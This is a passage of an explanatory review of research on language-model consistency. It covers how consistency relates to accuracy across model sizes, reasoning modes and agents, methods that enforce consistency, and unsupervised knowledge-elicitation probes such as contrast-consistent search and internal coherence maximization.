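These cases are not necessarily contradictions. An answer about the variables' values counts as correct only if every value is right, and the output may depend on just one of them. In the example, a model could give the correct value for "ans", 251502, and be wrong about the other two variables, which no longer matter once the loop has ended. It would contradict itself only if it gave one number for "ans" after the loop and another for the output. The researchers compared each answer with the correct one, not with the model's other answers, so we cannot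 tell from their results how often models contradicted themselves.

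## Are more capable models more consistent?

More capable models are usually more consistent, largely because they make fewer errors. This doesn't show that a particular answer is more likely to be right when a model keeps repeating it, or that making a model more consistent also makes it more accurate. For example, better training might raise both accuracy and consistency, even if forcing a model to be consistent doesn't improve its accuracy.

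### Accuracy and consistency across models

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. Each question had its original wording and five paraphrases, with the same four options in the same order. The average model chose the same option for all six wordings on 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

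The correlation between accuracy and consistency was +0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 among smaller models. Consistency was high among both the least and the most accurate models, and lower among those in between.

The independence baseline forms a U for yes/no questions, but it does not explain the U here, because these questions have four options. If a model with accuracy a makes independent errors, spread evenly over the three wrong options, its answers to two wordings should agree with probability a² + (1 − a)²/3. This is lowest at 25% accuracy, which is about where the weakest models are, so agreement should rise with accuracy across nearly all the models.

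| Accuracy | Two wordings agree (yes/no) | Two wordings agree (four options) | All six wordings agree (four options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 64% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 52% | 28% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 52% | 41% | 5% |
| 80% | 68% | 65% | 26% |
| 87% | 77% | 76% | 43% |

The formula therefore explains why consistency rises with accuracy among the better models, but not why the weakest models are so consistent. It also predicts too little consistency overall, because it doesn't account for some questions being much easier than others.

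The accuracy figures suggest a better explanation for the left side of the U. Six of the 34 models have almost identical scores on every benchmark, including 22% on one set of science questions, 25% on a test of common sense, 23% on MMLU, and 27% on a second science set. Random guessing would give about 25% on each, and with almost 19,000 MMLU questions it would hardly ever give 23%. The six models were probably choosing the same option number for every question. Their accuracy would then be the share of questions whose correct answer is in that position, and their paraphrase consistency would be close to 100%.

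All six are in the group of smaller models, but size probably doesn't explain their behaviour. One is Google's gemma-7b-it, but a later version of the same size averaged 59%. Another is the base version of a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, whose instruction-trained version averaged 63%. Every model known to be in the group of larger models averaged at least 72%, so that group has no comparably weak models. The opposite correlations may therefore reflect the range of accuracy in each group more than model size.

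*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) also found that accuracy and consistency are correlated, but with many exceptions. The study tested nine open models, from 7 to 405 billion parameters, on two sets of multiple-choice questions and one set of mathematics problems. It varied the prompt, the order of the options and the random seed for sampling, then measured the share of answer pairs that matched.

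On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama-3.1 70B was 6.6 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3 70B across different prompts but slightly less consistent (70.8% compared with 72%). Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters, was no more consistent than Llama-3.1 70B on that benchmark. On the mathematics problems, Llama-3 70B was slightly more accurate than Llama-3.1 8B but slightly less consistent.

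When only the random seed changed, the smallest model, Qwen-2 7B, was the most consistent on both multiple-choice sets. Its answers on MMLU-Pro matched 92.5% of the time, compared with 83.3% for Llama-3.1 405B. Qwen-2 7B's accuracy was low, but changing the seed mostly tests how strongly a model favours its first choice, whether or not that choice is correct.

The mismatch between consistency and accuracy was even clearer in a study of medical questions. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five models on 600 questions in five styles, including formal language, plain language and an instruction to answer as a doctor. Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, was the most consistent on all three question sets but the least accurate of the four models trained to follow instructions. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion, was the most accurate.

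| Question set | Gemma 2: agreement with its most common answer | Gemma 2: accuracy | Llama 3.2: agreement with its most common answer | Llama 3.2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 88.8% | 40.0% | 77.6% | 49.0% |
| Indian medical entrance exams | 85.1% | 43.5% | 77.4% | 55.5% |
| Questions about research abstracts | 84.5% | 33.0% | 80.7% | 65.0% |

Hariprasad concludes that accuracy and consistency are independent. Five small models are too few to establish that, and the differences between these two models were statistically significant for both accuracy and consistency only on the Indian exams. The result shows that the most consistent model can still be a poor choice. Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 inherited fixed response patterns, such as favoring certain option positions, from the larger model that trained it. Shuffling the options would have tested this,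 but the study did not do so.

### The effect of size within one family

These comparisons mix models from different companies, which differ in training data and methods as well as size. Faghih and colleagues reduced this problem by testing six models from one family, Qwen 3, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On average across four benchmarks, larger models were more accurate and less affected by paraphrasing.

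The table shows their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A mismatch means that either the model's answer to the original wording or its most common answer across all wordings was right, but not both. The last two columns compare the number of mismatches with the number expected if errors in these two answers were independent, calculated from the accuracy of each.

| Parameters | Accuracy, original wording | Mismatches | Mismatches expected from independent errors | κ |
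|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.7% | 17.7% | 47% | 0.63 |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1% | 11.4% | 29% | 0.61 |
| 4 billion | 90.8% | 5.7% | 17% | 0.66 |
| 8 billion | 93.2% | 4.8% | 14% | 0.66 |
| 14 billion | 94.6% | 3.3% | 12% | 0.72 |
| 32 billion | 94.2% | 4.1% | 13% | 0.67 |

Mismatches fell by about three quarters from the smallest model to the largest, but the expected number of mismatches fell almost as much. The improvement in κ, which corrects for accuracy, is small and could be due to chance. All the κ values are somewhat too high because the original wording counts towards the majority. On a harder set of 152 mathematics problems, κ ranges from 0.53 to 0.72 with no clear trend. The larger Qwen models were therefore more consistent mainly because they solved more problems.

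The pattern was different on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that most of the models could not answer. Here the graders labelled every answer correct, incorrect or not attempted:

| Model | Accuracy | Questions whose answers got more than one label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 4.2% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.9% | 4.2% |
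| GPT-4.1 Mini | 15.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 29.7% |

The smallest Qwen model looks very consistent because it never got a question right and most of its labels stayed the same. Llama 3.1 also looks consistent, but in a related test it declined to answer about 95% of SimpleQA questions. GPT-4.1 got far more questions right than its smaller version, and its labels varied more. A model can become less consistent as it learns some of the answers, because it gets a question right in some wordings and wrong in others.

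Faghih and colleagues also compared the share of questions that a model got right in at least one wording with the share it got right in every wording. The gap was widest for models with middling accuracy and narrower for the best ones. Accuracy alone would produce some of this pattern, since a model that is nearly always right rarely gets any wording wrong.

Models with similar accuracy on the original questions can differ much more on reworded versions. In Gu and Chen's test of logical rewording, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both got 98.9% of the original questions right, but GPT-5.4 answered every version correctly in 86.6% of sets, compared with 60.3% for GPT-5.4-mini. If each model's errors were independent across versions, multiplying its scores on the original and four common types of rewording would predict roughly 84% to 88% for GPT-5.4 and 57% to 59% for GPT-5.4-mini. The larger model's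 advantage therefore comes mainly from its accuracy on contrapositives and double negatives, and there is little sign that it connects the questions any better.

### The effect of reasoning

Researchers can make a tighter comparison using a model with a reasoning mode, because they can switch reasoning on and off without changing the model's parameters. Faghih and colleagues found that reasoning made the Qwen 3 models both more accurate and more consistent on average, although many answers still changed with the wording. With the questions about "all" and "some" left out, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's set-level score in Gu and Chen's test from 85.7% to 97.7%, while its accuracy on the original questions stayed at 99.7%.

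Prompting a model to reason may not have the same effect as a built-in reasoning mode. Lunardi and colleagues had models write five lines of reasoning for each question and took the majority answer. Accuracy usually rose by less than 3%, and consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%. Some models could not reliably follow the instructions and invented reasoning steps.

Reasoning can also make a model repeat its mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 questions from two Qwen 3 models, with reasoning on and off. The study measured the collision rate, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are identical. If a model's three wrong answers to a question are 12, 12 and 15, one of the three pairs matches, so the collision rate is 1/3.

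The collision rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on hard science questions with four options. Across all its replies to the mathematics problems, the model gave 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it.

Reasoning also changes which questions a model gets wrong, and hard questions might tend to produce one particular mistake. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The collision rate still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

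This effect barely changes overall consistency when accuracy is high. If a model is right 80% of the time on a question, two of its answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² × c, where c is the collision rate. Raising c from 0.38 to 0.51 adds half a percentage point to that probability, while raising accuracy to 90% adds about 15 points. Reasoning therefore makes answers more consistent mostly by making more of them right, but the remaining wrong answers are harder to notice because they vary less.

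### Agents and newer models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' reliability has improved much less than their accuracy. The study tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. Its reliability score combines an agent's consistency across runs, its robustness to faults and rewording, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. A small gain in the score therefore does not show how much consistency itself improved.

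One part of the score, outcome consistency, measures whether an agent keeps succeeding or keeps failing at the same task. An agent with success rate p on a task scores (2p − 1)² for that task, so it scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Accuracy sets a minimum for this metric, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. The average of squared numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average, so an agent with 80% accuracy must score at least 0.36, and one with 95% accuracy at least 0.81. Between 50% and 80% accuracy, agents have much more room to improve without becoming more consistent.

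The newest models in the paraphrase and rewording comparisons above are GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, which Gu and Chen tested in April 2026. Evidence on later models comes mainly from forecasting, where two studies that included Claude Opus 5 found that more accurate models were also more consistent. In tests on code, however, the more capable GPT-5.2 was less consistent than the much smaller GPT-5 Nano across different inputs to a program, though this may be because GPT-5.2 answered without reasoning.

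### Is a consistent answer more likely to be right?

A user cannot tell from a correlation between models whether to trust a particular answer. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested this with agents that searched a small collection of documents to answer questions. Four models attempted 200 questions ten times each, for a total of 8,000 runs. Mehta counted the different sequences of actions a model used across its ten runs on each question, such as searching for a term and then opening a document.

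All four models answered correctly more often on questions where they used at most two sequences than on questions where they used four or more. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 86.5% on the first group and 41.2% on the second, while Llama 3.1 70B's was 82.3% and 64.7%.

Difficulty explains much of this difference. An easy question may need one obvious search, so the agent takes the same path every time and gets the right answer. On a hard question, it may try several approaches and fail with all of them. Mehta therefore divided the questions into easy, medium and hard according to the average accuracy of the four models. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on the questions it handled consistently:

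| Model | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard, more lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +45.3 | +16.5 | +34.3 | −4.2 | +11.5 |
| GPT-5 | +32.8 | +6.8 | +15.0 | +8.9 | +16.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +26.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 | −5.8 | +9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +17.6 | +11.2 | +6.7 | −5.6 | +8.9 |

On hard questions, the advantage seemed to reverse for three of the four models, but the reversal disappeared when Mehta gave credit to answers that shared enough words with the official one. The original scoring required one answer to contain the other, so it rejected "Pasek and Paul" when the official answer was "Pasek & Paul". An agent that gave this answer in every run would look consistently wrong. One person checked the hard questions that models had handled consistently but apparently got wrong, and judged about 30% of the answers to be correct.

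Consistency still predicted accuracy for Gemini, GPT-5 and Llama after an adjustment for question difficulty, but not for Claude. The link was moderate for Gemini (a correlation of −0.49 between the number of sequences and accuracy) and weak for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each). The adjustment may have removed part of a real link, because each model's own results make up a quarter of the difficulty rating. There were also only 36 hard questions.

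An agent can run a question several times and answer only when the runs agree. Requiring three runs to agree raised Llama's accuracy from 73.6% to 87.2%, Claude's from 81.5% to 87.8% and GPT-5's from 79.6% to 88.1%, but these three models then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Gemini gained only 1.2 points. Taking the majority answer of three runs on every question added at most 2 points for any model. Many errors appeared in every run, so voting could not remove them.

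For some models, consistent answers are no more likely to be correct than inconsistent ones. Gemma 2 gave the same answer in all five styles to 127 (63.5%) of Hariprasad's 200 US medical questions. It was wrong on 77 of these, so it was right on at most 50, or 39%. Its majority answer was right on 80 of the 200 questions, so it was right on at least 30 of the other 73, or 41%.

More capable models can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.59 between agreement across samples and correctness. The correlation was weakest for the leading model in the study. On hard science questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed, that model was wrong 48% of the time. Althoubi cautions that this figure is hard to interpret precisely, because students submitted the runs separately and did not record which model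 versions they used. Some of the agreement also came from a preference for certain option positions.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. They call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in 15 random samples and in its most probable reply. As the models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

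Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a small model is consistently right on 50 and consistently wrong on 10. Its answers to the other 40 vary, and half of them are wrong. A larger model is consistently right on 80 and consistently wrong on 10, and its answers to the other 10 vary, again with half wrong. A consistent answer from the larger model is more likely to be right (89% against 83%). But two thirds of the larger model's errors are consistent, compared with one third of the small model's, so a user who checks for variation will detect a smaller share of the larger model's errors.

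Tan and colleagues confirmed that such checks fail on self-consistent errors. One common method samples several answers and treats differences in their meaning as a sign of possible error. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it scored 0.88 at separating varying errors from correct answers, but 0.46 for self-consistent errors, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

A second model may detect some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found more overlap, with confident errors often recurring across models from different companies, although it describes that comparison as exploratory.

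### Does making a model more consistent make it more accurate?

The simplest way to make a model more consistent across runs is to lower the temperature. Mehta tried this on 20 questions, with five runs at each setting. At a temperature of 0.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of 1.7 different sequences of actions per question and was right 85% of the time. At 0, it used the same sequence in every run of a question and was still right 85% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro went from 2.2 sequences to 1.0, and its accuracy stayed at 75%. The sample is small, but it shows that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

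A more elaborate method makes a model compare its answers. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, used the following steps:

1. A model writes four paraphrases of a question.
2. It answers each version separately.
3. It shortens each answer to one or two words.
4. It receives each version of the question again, with the short answers as options, and chooses the one that seems most correct.

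The study tested nine models on 817 questions designed to attract common misconceptions. The share of GPT-4's answer pairs that agreed rose from 48.2% before the procedure to 90.0% after it, according to a second model that judged whether one answer implied the other. Part of this increase comes from the method itself, because it gives every version of a question the same short list of possible answers. Shorter answers also contain fewer details that could differ.

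Raj and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models on answers that GPT-4 had produced in this way. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B Chat answered that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January, but when asked "At what point is the Earth nearest to the Sun?", it answered July. Afterward, it answered January both times.

People graded the model's answers to the test questions to see whether such changes made it more accurate overall. The table compares the original model with one fine-tuned on ordinary question-and-answer data and one fine-tuned on the Chain of Guidance data. Both fine-tuned models were trained with LoRA, an efficient method that trains only a small number of added parameters. The last column is the square of the accuracy, which is how often both answers would be right if errors were independent.

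| Model | Accuracy | Both answers in a pair right | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.9% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.3% | 32.5% | 27.4% |
| Chain of Guidance fine-tuning | 53.1% | 34.7% | 28.2% |

Fine-tuning on the Chain of Guidance data raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points more than ordinary fine-tuning did, on a test of about 80 questions, each in five versions. Compared with the original model, the share of pairs with two right answers rose by 2.1 points, less than the 3.3 points that the gain in accuracy alone would predict. The training data also included correct answers, so even the gain in accuracy may not have come from consistency. Fine-tuning made the models worse at GSM8K but barely changed their scores on several other benchmarks.

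*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* reported larger gains in accuracy (4.4 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 204 questions). But much of its procedure has little to do with removing contradictions. Answering "Unknown" to both a statement and its negation is already consistent, yet the method prompts the model to reconsider and, if neither answer changes, to answer two yes/no questions about what the premises prove. It reached that last step on 54% of questions for GPT-5.2 and 61% for Claude.

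This pressure was especially necessary for Claude, which had answered "unknown" to 75.5% of the questions when asked once. With the method, that fell to 58.8%, but Claude also gave definite answers to 21 questions whose correct answer was "unknown", up from 13. The method averaged between four and five requests per question. The researchers did not test whether repeated sampling with the same number of requests would have helped as much, and they name this as a natural next comparison.

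Faghih and colleagues had models write their own paraphrases of a question before answering it. On SimpleQA, this increased the share of correct answers for six of seven models, and it also led most of them to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%.

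Of the methods described in other sections, solver-based repairs and fine-tuning Alpaca-30B on replies that agreed improved accuracy, but ArbitrageForecaster made forecasts less accurate when it enforced the negation rule. A repair improves accuracy only if it tends to keep the right answer, for example because the model is more confident in it or because checking an answer is easier than producing one.

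### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test of whether more capable models are more consistent would compare how far each model's consistency exceeds its own independence baseline. It would also repeat each version of a question many times, to show which questions are hard for a model and how much of the disagreement among its answers is random.

The questions also need to be neither too easy nor too hard. Gu and Chen's original questions were easy for all seven model settings, with accuracy between 92.9% and 98.9%, while set-level scores ranged from 60.3% to 96.9%. The correlation between the two is about −0.24, but accuracy varied so little that we can conclude almost nothing from it about capable models in general. SimpleQA is too hard for small models, which get nearly every question wrong.

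To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train models of different sizes with the same data and methods. Models from one family come closer to this than models from different companies, but their training can still differ. For reasoning, Althoubi's design keeps the parameters, prompt and sampling settings the same. Applying it to linked questions would show whether reasoning connects a model's answers to each other or just makes each one more accurate. Shuffling the options in multiple-choice tests would prevent a model from looking consistent just because it always chooses the same position.

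To test whether consistency improves accuracy, researchers need a comparison group of models that gets the same number of requests, or the same amount of training, without the consistency rule. In training, neither group should receive the correct answers. Researchers could also train a third group to agree with one of its own answers, chosen at random. If that group improved as much as the group trained with the consistency rule, the gain would not depend on the rule selecting better answers.

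## Does high consistency show understanding?

The main reason to think that consistency shows understanding is that answers drawn from the same representation should agree. If a model represents the fact that bats are mammals once, and uses that representation whenever the fact matters, it should give compatible answers when asked whether a bat is a mammal, whether a bat is not a mammal, and whether bats feed their young on milk. If it had learned a separate response to each question, nothing would make those responses agree. Similarly, a model that works through a program once should give compatible answers about the program's output, its variables and the lines it runs.

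Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021) made an early version of the argument in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*: models that truly understood language would behave consistently, and the models of the time did not. This gives a reason to doubt that an inconsistent model understands language, but it doesn't show that a consistent one does. The researchers raised consistency by 13% on average when they also trained models to recognise paraphrases, which need not teach a model anything about the subject of the questions.

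A more direct way to look for a shared representation is to change one answer and see whether linked answers change too. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) describes a program trained to edit a model's parameters. After the program corrected wrong answers, paraphrase consistency on those facts rose from 61% to 95% on one dataset and from 25% to 85% on another. So an edit can make answers consistent across many wordings. But the low starting figures suggest that the model often had no single answer before the edit, and according to the study, editing can create a consistent belief where none existed.

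### Other routes to a high score

A high consistency score has at least four other possible explanations:

| Explanation | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer bias | A model always says yes, or always picks option B | Questions that require different answers, with the options shuffled |
| Memorised items | A model saw both versions of a question in training | New questions about invented facts |
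| One shortcut applied everywhere | A model predicts what a function does from its name | A function with a misleading name |
| Shared misconception | A model thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables | The correct answers |

Six of the models that Lunardi and colleagues tested probably had a fixed answer bias. Gemma 2, whose medical answers were consistent but often wrong, may have had one too. Some models predicted a program's output correctly after simulating the program incoherently, and they may have relied on a shortcut or memory.

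A model with a misconception can still have a single representation, just a wrong one. *From Form(s) to Meaning* therefore argues that consistent mistakes are better evidence of a shared representation than consistent correct answers. A model asked the same question in two languages may have learned the right answer separately from texts in each, but it is less likely to have learned the same wrong answer twice. The model in that study was always more consistent when its English answer was right, which suggests it had learned some of the right answers separately.

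This reasoning has two problems. A question often has one right answer and several wrong ones, so independent errors would be enough to make wrong answers agree less often than right ones. And if a misconception is common in both languages, a model can learn it separately in each, as easily as it can learn a fact.

### How much a pass or a failure is worth

Suppose that a model that understands a subject passes a consistency test 95% of the time, and a model that relies on a shortcut passes 60% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show that passing and failing can carry very different weight:

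| Result | Model that understands | Model with a shortcut | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 95% | 60% | Understanding, by about 1.6 to 1 |
| Failure | 5% | 40% | The shortcut, by 8 to 1 |

A tester who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely should put the chance of understanding at 61% after a pass and 11% after a failure.

Passing more tests is stronger evidence of understanding only if a shortcut could fail each test separately. Suppose a model that understands passes each test 95% of the time and a model using a shortcut passes 60% of the time. If the results are independent, ten passes in a row are about 99 times as likely from the model that understands. But a shortcut usually works on one kind of question and not on another. If it passes all ten tests in 60% of benchmarks and none in the rest, ten passes are about equally likely from either model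 (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and don't help distinguish them.

A test on which the shortcut should fail gives better evidence. If misleading function names reduce the pass rate to 10% for a model that relies on names, but a model that understands the code still passes 95% of the time, a single pass favours understanding by 9.5 to 1.

The 8 to 1 penalty for failing holds only if a model that understands hardly ever fails. People who understand a subject also make mistakes. If a model that understands passes only 80% of the time, a failure counts just 2 to 1 against understanding. The pass rate to expect depends on the test. The five people who answered BECEL's symmetry questions were inconsistent on 0.7% of them, and at that rate a failure would count about 57 to 1. People would do much worse on a long proof or a program with a thousand steps. The "potemkin" results, in which models defined concepts correctly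 and then misused them, are hard to interpret because nobody gave people the same tasks.

Repeating a question helps to distinguish a slip from a lasting contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's conflicting answers about the Ajay River recurred in most runs, so they were not slips. The invalid proof steps that leading models later rejected probably were slips.

### Questions on which every option is correct

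*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) separates consistency from accuracy by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so a model cannot do better by becoming better at finding the right answer.

One test compares what a model believes before and after its context (the text it has to work from) grows longer. The test is meant to show whether people can read that text as a record of the model's reasoning, which they can do only if the model's underlying belief changes along with what the text says.

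In an invented example, a model has to choose a day for a meeting, and everyone is free on all four days offered. If it chooses Tuesday and the text that follows gives no reason to change, it should still favour Tuesday. A model that always picks the first option would also pass, so the researchers designed the test to separate biases and reasoning failures from real changes of belief.

Tsujimura and colleagues found that increasing model size alone did not improve belief consistency, but further pre-training on code and mathematics did. However, the models given this further training also had more logical failures. The researchers conclude that belief consistency and "superficial consistency" are not necessarily linked.

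Both results can hold because keeping to a choice and reasoning correctly from it are separate abilities. A model could say throughout that the meeting is on Tuesday and still wrongly conclude that it comes after Wednesday's deadline. A test that counted only logical errors would rate this model as less consistent, even if its choice had become more stable. Since no option in this design is wrong, a perfect score shows that a model keeps to its choices, but not that it knows anything about the subject.

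The finding about size contrasts with *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, which found that consistency rose rapidly as OpenAI's models became larger and more capable. That study also used questions with several correct answers, but a model needed some arithmetic to make its next number in a sequence match the formula it gave, so better arithmetic could explain the improvement. Even the best model could not reliably judge whether its own answers were consistent.

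### Searching for knowledge inside a model

A model may represent a fact correctly and still state something false, for example because it is imitating mistaken text. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for such knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They guided the search with the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, without using correct answers. They expected few other features inside a model to follow this rule.

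Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

1. Write each yes/no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for each version. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the final word itself stands out less.
3. Train a probe, a small separate program, to turn the activations into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true.

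The training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first part penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 50%, because a probe that always gave 50% would otherwise get a perfect score.

| Probe's answers | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and consistent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
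| Slightly inconsistent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Calls both versions true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.45 |

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to encourage wrong answers. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to the same model stayed above 82%. So a model's activations can contain better answers than the ones it gives.

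Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting truth. The questions can be split into two groups in any way, for example by whether they have an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and let the probe answer p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first part of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0. The second part is also zero because either h or 1 − h is zero, so a probe that detects an even number of letters has a total loss of zero.

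They also proved that, after correcting a small bias in the formula, anyone can convert a probe into one for an arbitrary sorting without changing its loss. The conversion replaces the probe's probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe gives the unwanted answer.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds by applying CCS and similar methods to film reviews, using Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model. The probes normally learned whether a review was positive. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

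Real text rarely contains such an obvious distraction, so the researchers also tried adding a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the content of the review. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so her opinion helped predict what the text would say next, which may explain why it stood out in the activations. Even so, someone using the probes to find the truth would get Alice's opinion. In another test, the prompt described only Alice's general views, and almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion on texts about companies.

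The consistency rule may not have contributed much to the original results. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, made similar predictions from the same pairs of statements without using the rule. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that PCA was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features before the search begins by sorting the activations into clusters and adjusting each cluster separately. But it also acknowledges that the most prominent feature left after this adjustment may not be knowledge.

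### Choosing labels that fit together

A later method looks for consistency among a model's labels instead of its activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximization, or ICM. A search program labels a set of statements true or false and tries to maximise this score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

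Mutual predictability measures how well the pre-trained model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets how much it counts. If the labels mark correct solutions to mathematics problems as true and incorrect ones as false, the model can pick up the pattern and predict each label from the rest. But labels that are all the same are also easy to predict. The second part of the score is meant to prevent such uniform labelling with simple rules, for example that two different answers to one problem cannot both be true. As worded, that rule still allows every solution to be labelled false.

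The program starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks a statement, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels. These models did as well as those fine-tuned on correct labels at judging mathematics solutions and common misconceptions. They did better than models trained on crowdsourced human labels at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. ICM was about 80% accurate at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, compared with 60% for people.

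ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers wanted labels based on a private preference for poems that mention the sun, because the model had no reason to connect a poem's quality with the sun. Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, adds that the method cannot handle long inputs, because the prompt has to hold many labelled examples. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the failure on poems. It proves that making a model's behaviour more coherent improves accuracy when the pre-trained model is already a good approximation of the process that produced the data. Coherence can then bring out only what the model has already learned, which did not include the researchers' preference for the sun.

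In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how much of ICM's success depends on its search. They had a model label its training examples in the ordinary way, removed contradictions and fine-tuned the model on the result. This almost matched training on correct labels for mathematics and helpfulness, but not for misconceptions. Even prompts with randomly labelled examples recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correct ones. Much of the improvement may therefore come from showing the model what the task looks like.

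The rule for the questions about misconceptions may also have leaked correct answers. It counted two labels as compatible only if they matched when the official labels matched and differed when the official labels differed. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and the dataset offers several answers, all false. The rule required these to have the same label, so recognising one as false was enough to label the rest correctly.

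Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on the helpfulness data, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were correct. A user without correct answers to check against would not know when to stop the search.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and other methods under less favourable conditions. In place of ICM they used a cheaper method, bootstrapping, in which a model's labels from one round serve as examples in the next. Earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's. They made the task harder in three ways:

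- **A more prominent feature than truth.** When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. When asked whether political claims were factually correct, almost all of them produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their truth.
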